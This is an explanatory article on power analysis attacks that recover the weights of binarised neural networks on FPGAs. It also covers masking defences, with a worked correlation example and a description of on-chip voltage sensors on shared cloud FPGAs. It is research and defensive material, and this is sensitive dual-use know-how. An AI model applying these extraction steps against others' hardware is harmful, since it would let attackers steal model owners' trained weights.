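# Power analysis of binarised neural networks on FPGAs, and masking as a defence

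## What does a binarised neural network on an FPGA compute, and who would want to read it?

Power analysis extracts secrets from a chip by measuring how much electricity it draws while it works. Cryptographers introduced it in the 1990s to recover secret keys from smart cards and similar devices. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) dates the first results against neural networks to 2018. Researchers have since shown that a device's power draw can reveal the architecture and trained parameters of the network running on it.

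A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network in which nearly all parameters are stored in one bit each. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic a designer can configure after manufacture. Meyers (2026), a thesis on power leakage from neural network accelerators on FPGAs, notes that people use FPGAs to run neural networks in the cloud and in edge and embedded devices because they give fast inference on little energy. A small BNN fits entirely on one FPGA. Power analysis works against BNNs on FPGAs, and researchers have adapted masking from cryptography as a defence. Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares and computes on the shares without recombining them. Anuj Dubey and Aydin Aysu at North Carolina State University, working with Rosario Cammarota at Intel, produced the first masked designs.

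### One neuron, worked by hand

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron takes a list of numbers x₁ … x_N from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b)

The result a, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Training finds good weights and biases, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. Inference applies the trained network to new inputs, and the chip here performs only inference.

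Ordinary networks store their weights as 32- or 64-bit floating-point numbers. A BNN restricts its weights and activations to −1 and +1, which the hardware stores as the bits 0 and 1. The biases stay ordinary integers. BNNs can still be accurate on small image tasks. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard BNN's accuracy as 99.04% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 88.60% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

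Take a neuron with five inputs:

| Input | Weight | Product | Input bit | Weight bit | XNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to +1. The right-hand half of the table reaches the same answer without any multiplication. XNOR is the logic gate that outputs 1 when its two input bits agree, and two numbers of size one have the product +1 exactly when their signs agree, so one XNOR gate does the work of a multiplier. The circuit then only has to count the ones (hardware designers call this a popcount). If c of the N products are +1, the other N − c are −1, and the sum is c − (N − c), that is

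sum = 2 × count − N

Here the count is 3 and the sum is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, as before. With a bias of −2, the total is −1. The usual activation function in a BNN is the sign function, which gives +1 for a total of zero or more and −1 otherwise, so this neuron outputs −1. If the second weight changes from +1 to −1, the count rises to 4, the sum to 3 and the total to +1, so the output becomes +1. Changing one weight always moves the sum by exactly 2, whether or not the output changes, so an attacker who can see traces of the sum can learn more than one who sees only the output.

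Unlike the later layers, the first layer takes 8-bit inputs, because reducing each pixel to black or white would lose too much detail. Its weights are still ±1, so the circuit needs no multiplier and keeps or negates each pixel according to the weight bit.

### The same sum as a circuit

An FPGA does all of this with a few kinds of components. Look-up tables (LUTs) are small memories that can act as any logic gate with a few inputs. Flip-flops each hold one bit, which can change only when the chip's clock ticks, and a row of flip-flops is called a register. Larger blocks of on-chip memory, called block RAM, can hold the weights.

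*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) started from an unprotected design built for speed. It classifies MNIST digits, whose 28 by 28 pixels give 784 inputs, through three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,024 neurons each and an output layer of ten. The design sums each neuron's inputs with an adder tree. The first stage adds the inputs in pairs, the second adds those results in pairs, and after ten stages one number is left. Registers between the stages let stage one start on the next neuron while stage two works on the current one, so the tree finishes about one neuron per clock tick. The network has 3,082 neurons, which is consistent with the paper's figure of roughly 3,000 ticks per image. Every layer uses the same tree, which has only 784 inputs, so in the later layers LUTs first combine the 1,024 one-bit products into 512 two-bit sums.

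Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) aimed for a small circuit in their next design, described in *BoMaNet*. It has a single adder and an accumulator, a register that holds the running total, and it adds one product to that total on each tick. The network has hidden layers of 1,010 neurons and about 2.84 million weights, and an inference takes 2.8 million ticks, or one per weight.

In both designs, a neuron's last step is the activation, which needs almost no hardware. Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise, so BoMaNet computes the sign function with a single inverter on that bit. The output layer has no activation. Its ten sums are scores for the digits 0 to 9, and the circuit keeps a running maximum and outputs the digit with the highest score.

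Designers like BNNs for this job because their weights take up little memory. The MaskedNet network has about 2.9 million weights, which need about 360 kilobytes at one bit each but would need more than 11 megabytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

### Why the power supply carries information

Raising a wire in a modern chip from 0 to 1 draws charge from the supply, lowering it to 0 drains that charge, and a wire that keeps its value uses very little power. The chip's power draw therefore follows the number of bits that change, which depends on the data.

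Registers show this most clearly. Dubey and colleagues targeted them because they draw a significant amount of power compared with the logic between them, especially on FPGAs. All registers also switch on the same clock edge, so their power draw adds up to one sharp pulse, whereas the LUT outputs settle at scattered times between clock edges.

The standard way to predict how much power a register draws is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between its old and new values. Suppose an accumulator holds 6 (0110 in binary) and the next pixel has the value 2. If the weight is +1, the register goes to 8 (1000), and three bits change. If the weight is −1, it goes to 4 (0100), and one bit changes. The attacker knows the pixel and wants the weight, and the predicted power differs between the two possible weights.

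A two-bit difference has a tiny effect on power compared with everything else on the chip, so one measurement will not show it. Attackers record the chip's power during many inferences, one trace per inference, and compare the traces with the power they would expect under each guess.

### The attacker

The papers on masked BNNs share a threat model taken from cryptography with few changes. A company trains a network in a place it trusts, loads it into a device and sells the device. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2023), the adversary is the untrusted end user, who can run the device as often as they like, on inputs of their own choosing, with a probe on the power line. The attack that MaskedNet describes requires less, since the attacker only has to know the inputs, not choose them, and never uses the network's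 outputs.

All the papers also assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, and BoMaNet assumes the attacker knows every logic gate in the circuit. Cryptographers have long assumed the same of ciphers, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. Here the secret is the weights and biases, and the attacker wants their exact values. The papers don't consider an attacker who injects faults or listens on the bus while the weights are loading, and ModuloNET also excludes attackers who first practise on an identical device that they fully control.

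An attacker does not need physical access to the device. Cloud providers rent out FPGAs, and two customers who share one chip also share its power supply. One of them can build a power sensor, called a time-to-digital converter, from ordinary FPGA parts. It measures how far a signal gets through a chain of delay elements in a fixed time, a distance that shrinks when the supply voltage dips. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues, in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* (2022), recovered BNN weights this way. They needed 25,000 sensor readings, compared with 400 traces from an oscilloscope on the board. Their demonstration covered only the first three weights, and they placed 256 copies of the arithmetic unit on the chip to strengthen the signal. They expect the attack to work with fewer copies and more measurements. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators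 in Shared FPGAs* (2026), reviewing an earlier attack that recovered input images through such a sensor, remarks that binary weights produce particularly strong and distinct power signatures.

Older and easier side channels, such as timing and memory access, do not work on these designs. Timing attacks exploit programs whose running time depends on the weights, such as one that skips zeros. The BNN circuits perform the same operations in the same order, and take the same number of clock cycles, whatever the weights are. Memory-access attacks track which addresses a processor visits, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes cache and memory access patterns as the primary route for software side-channel attacks. The BNN circuits keep all the weights on the chip, so there is no external memory traffic to watch. Their power draw still depends on the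 weights, because networks with different weights flip different bits at each step.

### What the weights are worth

The usual motive for stealing a network's weights is money. Training takes data, computing time and skilled people, and someone who copies the weights avoids paying for them. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of more than $4.6 million for training one recent model, and ModuloNET cites a report of $10 million. Those models are far larger than any in these experiments, which use a digit recogniser with no resale value as a stand-in for a commercial network that researchers could not easily publish.

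Attackers also have other reasons to want a network's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the weights of a spam or abuse filter make it easy to construct inputs that get past it, and that a network's weights can sometimes be used to reconstruct private training data, such as the faces of particular people.

Weights are also hard to keep secret. A cryptographic device can change its key before an attacker has gathered enough traces, but a network keeps the same weights for as long as it is in service. Dubey and colleagues observe that nothing then limits how many traces an attacker can collect.

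### Could an attacker just ask questions?

An attacker who can feed inputs to a network and read its answers might try to work out the weights from those alone, without a probe. Carlini and his co-authors showed how to do this for networks with the ReLU activation, max(x, 0). The output of such a network changes at a constant slope except where a neuron switches on or off, and the size of the jump in slope there reveals that neuron's weights. After recovering one layer, the attacker removes its effect and starts on the next. For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and a single output, about 100,000 parameters, the attack took about three million (2^21.5) queries.

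Side-channel papers often compare that number with their own trace counts. The attack on the unprotected MaskedNet design became statistically significant after about 45,000 traces, and the attacker can reuse the same traces to recover further weights. Dubey and colleagues conclude that measurement needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than mathematical extraction. Measurement surely does need fewer, but the two figures come from different networks, and the query attack would not work on a BNN. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic and a full numerical output, and they call ReLU the one assumption fundamental to their work. A BNN's sign activation has no slope to measure, and an attacker cannot change an 8-bit pixel by as little as a millionth.

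A device that reports only one of ten digits reveals at most 3.3 bits per query. If the BNN's 2.9 million weight bits could take any values, an attacker would therefore need at least about 880,000 queries to recover them all, whatever the method, and no known method comes close to that minimum. A power trace is not subject to this limit because it records the whole computation and not just the answer.

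Query attacks have advanced quickly since 2020, though on ReLU networks. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) already contained a proof that extracting certain networks takes a number of queries exponential in their width. For other networks, the original attack needed exponential time to find the signs of the weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presented a polynomial-time method and demonstrated it on a network with 1.2 million parameters. However, *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reported that earlier attacks could barely get past the third layer, and presented the first complete extraction of trained eight-layer networks, with eight neurons in each layer.

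Those attacks use numerical outputs. A device that outputs only a label, as the digit recognisers here do, is much harder to attack. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that some of the events an attacker must observe become exponentially rarer as networks get deeper. The first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks came in September 2026, in Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. It recovered MNIST networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer and around 14,000 weights, using 2^32.3 queries (about five billion) for four hidden layers and 2^36.6 (about a hundred billion) for six. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the label-only problem is still open for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, when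 they use max pooling, a common step that keeps the largest value in each small patch.

Power measurement also has limits, and its results have not matched the enthusiasm for it. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues note in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that published power attacks recover a handful of weights, mostly from the first layers. They simulated an attacker with noiseless measurements against a trained eight-layer network in 16-bit floating point, and even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight exactly. The same kind of attacker needs fewer than ten traces for AES, the standard cipher. The researchers attribute the difficulty to floating-point rounding, which makes neighbouring weights produce identical sums, and to less varied data in the deeper layers, which makes wrong guesses harder to rule out.

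A BNN removes the first difficulty, because its sums are exact integers and each weight has two candidate values, compared with tens of thousands for a 16-bit weight. The second difficulty could well remain in a BNN. Qaiss and colleagues did not test one, and the hardware attacks on BNNs have concentrated on the first layer, where the attacker knows the inputs.

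## How do power measurements reveal the weights?

Differential power analysis (DPA) recovers a secret a few bits at a time. The attacker picks a register whose contents depend on a known input and a few secret bits, then predicts how much power the register would draw for every possible setting of those bits. The attacker then finds the setting whose predictions best fit the power traces. Dubey and colleagues used this method on the unprotected MaskedNet design, whose adder tree sums 784 pixels in ten stages. They measured the fit with a correlation coefficient, and many papers call this version of DPA correlation power analysis.

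### Sixteen guesses for one register

A first-stage register in the tree holds the sum of two pixels, each kept or negated according to its weight. If the pixels are a and b, the register can hold a + b, a − b, −a + b or −a − b. A second-stage register holds the sum of two first-stage values, so it depends on four pixels and four weights. The four weights have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings.

The attacker runs the device on many random images and keeps the images and the power traces. For every image and each of the 16 settings of the four weights, the attacker computes the value that the second-stage register would take. The prediction is the Hamming distance between that value and the one the register held a clock tick earlier. On every tick, the register replaces one neuron's partial sum with the next neuron's, which uses the same four pixels but its own four weights. If the circuit clears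 its registers at the start, the earlier value for the first neuron is zero. For every later neuron, the earlier value is a sum whose weights the attacker has just recovered.

Because the ten stages all work on different neurons, it is easy to lose track of which register holds which sum. Dubey and colleagues wrote a simulator that computes every register's value on every tick for all the possible weight settings. It counts the bits that change in each register and adds up the counts to model the whole tree's power draw on that tick.

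### A worked example

This example uses pixel values between 0 and 15 and an eight-bit register. With real 8-bit pixels, a second-stage register needs 11 bits. The register starts at zero, so the number of bits that change is the number of ones in the new value. The secret weights are +1, −1, +1 and +1.

The first image has the pixels 9, 4, 2 and 6. Under the correct guess, the two first-stage registers hold 9 − 4 = 5 and 2 + 6 = 8. The second-stage register then holds 13, which is 00001101 in binary, so three bits change. Under the guess that all four weights are +1, the sum is 21, or 00010101, and three bits also change. The attacker therefore cannot tell the two guesses apart from this image and has to use more.

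The table gives the predicted bit changes for six images under four of the 16 guesses. The last column is an invented power measurement, the sum of a constant 20 units, one unit for each bit that actually changed, and an error of at most one unit.

| Pixels | + − + + (correct) | − + − − | + − − + | + + + + | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 2, 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 1, 12, 3, 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
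| 7, 3, 8, 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| 2, 14, 5, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| 10, 1, 4, 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 5, 10, 1, 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 28 |
| **Correlation with power** | **0.92** | **−0.89** | **0.69** | **−0.32** | |

The bottom row is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For one guess, let hᵢ be the predicted number of bit changes for image i and pᵢ the measured power, and let h̄ and p̄ be their averages over all images. Then

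r = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² )

The coefficient ranges from −1 to +1. It is +1 when the power rises in exact proportion to the prediction and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. For the correct guess, the numerator is 25 and the two sums under the root are about 24.8 and 30, which gives 25 / √745 = 0.92. The constant 20 units don't affect the result because the formula uses only differences from the average, so the attacker needs to know only how the total power varies, not how much the rest of the chip draws.

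A real trace has many samples, and the attacker computes r separately at each one. For the correct guess, r peaks when the register updates and stays near zero elsewhere. The timing of the peak is a useful check, since a peak at the wrong time probably comes from another operation.

### How small the real signal is

A real measurement is much noisier than the invented one. The tree's structure implies that the target is one of about 790 registers that can all change on the same tick, and bit changes in the others are noise to the attacker. This noise averages out slowly. Even when prediction and power are unrelated, the correlation r over N traces scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and 99.99% of values lie within about 3.9/√N of zero.

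Dubey and colleagues used that 99.99% level to judge success. They collected 100,000 traces, and the correct guess passed the threshold after about 40,000 to 45,000. At 45,000 traces the threshold is about 0.018, so the correlation that reveals the weights is roughly a fiftieth of the one in the table.

Of the other 15 guesses, 14 showed no detectable correlation. In the worked example, a guess with only one wrong weight still reached a correlation of 0.69, because its sum often has the same sign as the real one and the high bits of the register then agree. The real result does not contradict this, because the threshold at 100,000 traces is about 0.012, and a guess with less than two-thirds of the correct guess's correlation would have fallen below it. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed to detect it.

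The 15th wrong guess did produce a peak. It was the correct guess with all four signs reversed, like the second column of guesses in the table. Reversing the weights turns the sum S into −S, and in two's complement a circuit negates a number by inverting every bit and adding one. Most ones become zeros and most zeros become ones, so when the correct guess predicts many bit changes, the reversed guess predicts few. Its correlation therefore has about the same size but the opposite sign. Dubey and colleagues expected this peak and note that it does not affect the attack. In the worked example, an attacker who knows that more bit changes mean more power can discard the negative correlation.

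The same problem is worse in floating-point networks. Floating-point formats store the sign in its own bit, so when all the inputs are non-negative, a weight and its negative produce sums that differ in little besides that bit, and the two sets of predictions rise and fall together. Qaiss and colleagues had to use the next layer to find the right signs. If they had chosen the wrong sign for a group of weights, they computed the wrong inputs for that layer, and the correlations there dropped.

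### From four weights to the whole network

An attacker could target any stage of the tree, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with depth. Each stage doubles the number of weights that a register depends on, which squares the number of settings:

| Stage | Weights behind one register | Possible settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 784 | 2⁷⁸⁴ |

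At the second stage, the 784 weights of a first-layer neuron fall into 196 groups of four. The attacker tests 16 settings for each group, 3,136 in total, and can use the same traces for every group. At the tenth stage, there are too many settings for any computer to try them all.

Once the attacker knows all the weights, they can target the bias, which the circuit adds to the finished sum after the tenth stage. They can compute that sum for every image, so the bias is the only unknown in the addition. They can then guess its value and correlate as before. Dubey and colleagues also suggest attacking the output of the activation function, since the sign of the total depends on the bias.

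With the weights and biases of the first layer, the attacker can compute every first-layer activation for every image. These activations are the inputs to the second layer, so the attacker can repeat the attack there. Guessing weights takes a little more computation in the hidden layers, because the circuit adds the one-bit products in pairs before they enter the tree, so a first-stage register depends on four weights.

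In principle, the attacker can continue like this to the output layer. Dubey and colleagues describe the whole procedure, but their attack on the baseline demonstrates it for one group of four weights, out of about 2.9 million in the network. Scaling it up mostly requires more computation and getting every group right. A wrong weight in an early layer gives wrong sums, some of which will produce wrong inputs for later layers.

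Collecting the traces is relatively easy. The researchers ran the design on a SAKURA-X, a board made for side-channel experiments, which has a Xilinx Kintex-7 FPGA. The chip draws its power through a 10-milliohm resistor, and the voltage across the resistor shows how much current the chip is drawing. An oscilloscope sampled the amplified voltage 250 million times a second. The FPGA ran at 24 MHz, so each clock cycle got about ten samples. An inference took 3,192 cycles, so 45,000 inferences take about six seconds to compute, although an oscilloscope needs longer to store the traces.

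### Two trace counts

MaskedNet's abstract also reports that an attack on the unprotected implementation needs only 200 traces. The 40,000 to 45,000 traces above are for a different circuit.

The larger number is for the second-stage attack on four weights in the unmasked baseline design. The smaller one comes from the masked design with its random number generator (PRNG) switched off. Without fresh random numbers the shares no longer hide anything, and Dubey and colleagues treat the design as equivalent to an unmasked one. They ran this test to check that their equipment and software could find a leak. They attacked a second-stage register, the first neuron's activation and the first neuron of the output layer, and saw clear peaks for all three. They report success at about 200 traces but don't give a separate count for each target.

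With its PRNG off, the masked design has no more secrecy than the baseline, but its hardware is still different. It sends the two shares through the tree one after the other, uses modified adders, and computes activations in a chain of 19 LUTs. Its registers therefore switch differently, and there is no reason to expect an attack to need the same number of traces. At 200 traces, the 99.99% threshold is about 0.28, so the correlation must have been about 15 times stronger than in the baseline attack, a large gap that the paper does not explain.

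An attacker needs 40,000 to 45,000 traces to steal the weights from an ordinary BNN accelerator of this type. The 200-trace figure, measured with the masked design's PRNG off, is the right comparison for the same design with its PRNG on, because only the random numbers differ. Neither figure applies to other devices. Dubey and colleagues point out that their board has little noise, which favours the attacker, and that an attack in the field would need more traces. A later attack on a BNN coprocessor for a RISC-V processor took about 6,000 traces.

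### Measuring from inside the chip

Dubey and colleagues' attack on a shared FPGA uses the same statistics with a different instrument. The target circuit has one accumulator, and the attacker predicts the Hamming distance between consecutive running totals. An accumulator has no tree structure to divide the weights into groups, so the attacker recovers them in order. The attacker uses a table of all 2ⁿ possible settings to guess the first n weights, then continues from the recovered total to the next n. The researchers used n = 3, so they tested eight guesses at a time.

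The attacker measures power with a time-to-digital converter, which they build from the FPGA's own components. They feed a clock signal into one end of a long chain of buffers, each of which delays the signal slightly. Latches along the chain record how many buffers the high half of the clock pulse has passed before the clock goes low. When the victim draws more power, the supply voltage dips and the buffers slow down, so the count falls.

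The first part of the chain only adds delay, since the differences appear towards the end, and ordinary LUTs are enough for this. The observed part uses the carry logic that FPGAs have for fast addition. Its elements have very short delays, so the sensor can detect smaller changes in voltage. An encoder turns the pattern in the latches into a number, and the attacker's circuit stores these numbers and sends them to a computer for the correlation step.

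This attack needed 25,000 sensor readings, fewer than the 45,000 traces of the MaskedNet baseline, but that does not show that the remote attack is easier. The victim's 256 copies of the arithmetic unit all switched the same bits at the same moment, and a single unit produced too little signal on this board.

The experiment also made timing easier for the attacker. The controller started the victim and the sensor at the same time, so all the traces lined up. A real attacker cannot see when the victim starts. Dubey and colleagues suggest recording at random times and aligning the traces afterwards, using the sharp drop in the count that each addition causes. The attacker must also know the victim's inputs. An attacker who owns the device knows them, but one who rents part of the same chip may not.

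The biggest obstacle to the attack is how cloud providers rent out FPGAs. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* notes that Amazon's cloud still gives each FPGA to one customer at a time, including in the F2 machines it introduced in December 2024. The attack therefore has no obvious target among Amazon's machines for now, though researchers have built systems for sharing an FPGA and cloud providers are exploring the idea.

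Earlier remote attacks targeted input images and network structures, which are easier to recover than weights. In 2021, Moini and colleagues used a time-to-digital converter to recover MNIST images from a BNN as it classified them. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the attacker knew the network completely and placed the sensor next to the victim's circuit. That year, much the same team also used this kind of sensor to recover a network's structure. Zhang and colleagues did so with ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose frequency changes with the supply voltage. These attacks compared a new trace with stored profiles of known images or structures. According to Dubey and colleagues, 10 traces were enough to profile an image and 50 to profile a structure.

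The 2026 work on shared FPGAs reconstructed colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels rather than small greyscale digits. The victim circuit contained only the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small groups of weights, called kernels, across an image. A trained model then recoloured and enlarged what the sensor picked up, so some detail in the reconstructed pictures comes from that model rather than the measurements.

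Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026), in *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, have since used an on-chip sensor to recover a larger weight. They attacked a 16-bit weight in LeNet, a small convolutional network, on a Zynq-7020 FPGA. Such a weight has 65,536 candidates. To isolate the weight, they set every pixel except one to zero, so the sum consisted of a single product. After 20,000 traces, the correct candidate had the highest correlation, 0.049. Attacks that predicted only one bit of the product failed even with 100,000 traces. The results were again symmetric between positive and negative candidates, with many smaller peaks at candidates one bit away from the correct weight. A BNN weight has no such similar candidates, because its only alternative is its negative.

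### How far the attack reaches now

The first well-known extraction of weights by a physical side channel was CSI NN, which Batina and colleagues published in 2019. It targeted two microcontrollers, small processors that carry out one instruction after another, and measured their electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the current much as power draw does. As Méndez Real and Salvador describe it, the attacker multiplied a known input by a guessed weight and correlated the product with the signal. These microcontrollers reset their data bus to zeros before each instruction, so the attacker could predict the signal from the number of ones in the product, without knowing any earlier value. The attacker identified the activation functions by how long they took. The copied networks lost little accuracy, 0.01% for a small fully connected network and 0.36% for a convolutional one.

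A microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, whereas an accelerator performs hundreds at once. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how much this parallelism helps the defender. They put a row of multiply-and-add units on an Artix-7 FPGA and gave every unit the same input at the same time, each with its own 8-bit weight, as happens when an accelerator computes several neurons in parallel. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover two weights together. With eight or more units, they could not recover any weight from 100,000 traces. Even with one unit, the correct guess had only a slightly higher correlation than the best wrong guess (about 0.79 compared with 0.77).

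The MaskedNet attack nevertheless succeeded while hundreds of registers were switching, probably because those registers did not all depend on the same input. In the adder tree, the other second-stage registers hold sums of other pixels, so their power draw is unrelated to the attacker's predictions and averages out over many traces. In the design of Brosch and colleagues, every unit works on the same input, so the other units' power draw also depends on that input. That part of the noise does not average out, and it can favour a wrong guess over the correct one. In their noiseless simulations, wrong guesses overtook the correct one at about 15 units. Brosch and colleagues restrict their result to circuits whose parallel units share an input. This would include a BNN accelerator that computed many neurons at once from the same pixels, but it excludes the MaskedNet and accumulator designs.

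When an attacker measures the power of the whole chip, the layout of an accelerator can matter more than its size. An attacker can get around this by holding a small electromagnetic probe over one part of the chip, and Brosch and colleagues conclude that attacks on larger arrays will need one. The probe picks up signals from fewer units at a time, but the attacker needs close access to the chip and often has to open its package.

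On commercial hardware too, a network's structure leaks more readily than its weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial accelerator for Xilinx FPGAs in which layer types are recognisable by eye. Convolutions appear as repeating patterns and ReLU activations as sharp spikes, although counting the layers is harder on parallel hardware. According to a summary by Brosch and colleagues, Gongye and colleagues also extracted weights from the first two layers on a highly parallel accelerator. Gongye's method worked only for kernels with one input channel and one output channel, and a second channel made the attack more complicated.

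Graphics processors (GPUs) also leak. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from the first two layers of an image classifier on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small GPU computers for cameras, robots and drones. They removed the heatsink, put an electromagnetic probe near the chip, and used up to 20 million traces. On one board, collecting the traces took ten days, and recovering each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes of computation. They had first used an identical board to find out when each weight leaks. The network's weights were random, not trained.

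*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern GPUs, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, both well below the millions needed in BarraCUDA. Part of the improvement comes from adding up the predicted power of all the threads that use the same weight at the same time. A convolutional network also uses each weight at many moments, as it processes different positions in the image. By combining three of these moments, the researchers found one weight after little more than 10,000 traces. Their attack relied on chosen inputs, with three out of every four set to zero. The fully connected BNNs in the masking papers use each weight only once per inference, so an attacker could not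 combine moments in this way.

The same researchers placed an antenna a metre from a desktop GPU, behind glass, while it ran a small language model. The signal depended measurably on the model's weights. They present this as an exploratory result, and it is far from enough to steal a language model.

None of these attacks copied a whole trained network of realistic depth, and Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack on an edge device that has. In their noiseless simulations, matching a network's accuracy without necessarily recovering its exact weights took 5,000 traces for eight layers and 20,000 for 11. For 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation for that attempt cost more than $5,000. The number of layers affected the difficulty of the attack more than the number of weights did.

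They then added noise at a level estimated from the BarraCUDA measurements and attacked a trained network with 12.24 million simulated traces. They recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, but only 1.74% of the second layer's, partly because errors in recovering one weight affect the attack on the next. Earlier papers had often avoided this problem by using the true values of the preceding weights. Earlier researchers also misjudged the deeper layers because they tested networks with random weights. Data passing through an untrained network tends to overflow or shrink towards zero, so attacks fail in layers where they would still work on a trained network.

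Qaiss and colleagues think that integer networks may be easier to attack than the floating-point ones they simulated, but leave the question to future work. For BNNs, there is little evidence from deeper layers. The MaskedNet test with the PRNG off found a peak in the output layer, which shows that the last layer leaks as well as the first. But to predict values there, an attacker needs correct inputs to that layer, and so must first recover the three hidden layers almost without error, which no one has yet shown on an FPGA.

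The attacks described here use a simple power model in which every bit that changes consumes the same power. Profiled attacks, such as the one on floating-point weights in *Guess My Weight* (2026), instead use a model learned from a device the attacker controls. Second-order attacks combine two leaking values to get past masking.

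## How does masking work, and what does it mean to prove a gadget secure?

Masking protects against DPA by making register contents unpredictable. The chip uses a fresh random number to split each sensitive value into pieces called shares, then stores and computes on only those shares. The attacker doesn't know the random numbers, so even predictions based on the correct weights no longer correlate with the power consumption.

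### Splitting a value

In the worked example, the second-stage register held the sum 13, which is 00001101 in eight bits. Boolean masking splits this value into two shares using exclusive-OR (XOR, written ⊕), which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ. If the chip draws the random share 10110010, the other share is 00001101 ⊕ 10110010 = 10111111. XORing the two shares gives 13 again.

Arithmetic masking splits a value into shares that add up to it modulo a fixed number, meaning that totals wrap around to zero when they reach that number. For example, if the value is 13, the modulus is 256 and the random share is 200, the other share is 69, because 200 + 69 = 269 and 269 − 256 = 13.

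Suppose the attacker manages to read the 69. If the secret is 13, the random share was 200. If the secret is 21, the random share was 208. Every possible secret fits exactly one random share, and all 256 random shares are equally likely, so a 69 turns up with probability 1/256 whatever the secret is. In general, if the chip draws x₀ uniformly and sets x₁ = x − x₀ mod K, then

P(x₁ = v | x = s) = P(x₀ = s − v mod K) = 1/K

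for every secret s and every reading v. The same holds for Boolean shares with XOR in place of subtraction. One share alone therefore carries no information at all, however precisely the attacker measures it.

The two shares together reveal the secret, and their combined power consumption still depends on it. A secret bit of 0 has the shares 0, 0 or 1, 1, so the two registers contain either no ones or two. A secret bit of 1 has the shares 0, 1 or 1, 0, so they always contain exactly one. The average is one in both cases, so an attack that compares averages finds nothing. But the spread differs, and a second-order attack uses that difference. It needs more traces because noise obscures the spread more than the average. Faust, Grosso and colleagues noted in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (2018) that if the shares leak separately and with enough noise, the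 number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the circuit's size grows roughly with the square. The masked BNNs use two shares and aim only for first-order security.

### Sums are easy, products are not

A masked circuit must never bring the two shares of a value together, so it has to compute on them separately. With addition this is simple. Let 13 have the shares 200 and 69, and let 21 have the shares 50 and 227. Adding the first shares gives 250, and adding the second shares gives 296, or 40 modulo 256. The results are valid shares of 34, since 250 + 40 = 290 and 290 − 256 = 34. XOR works the same way on Boolean shares:

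a ⊕ b = (a₀ ⊕ b₀) ⊕ (a₁ ⊕ b₁)

The circuit inverts a bit by inverting one of its shares and leaving the other unchanged. All these operations are linear (or affine, in the case of inversion) and need no new random numbers.

AND doesn't work share by share. Let a = 1 have the shares 0 and 1, and let b = 1 have the shares 1 and 0. Then a₀b₀ = 0 and a₁b₁ = 0, which recombine to 0, although 1 AND 1 is 1. AND on single bits is multiplication, and multiplying out the shares gives four products:

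ab = (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

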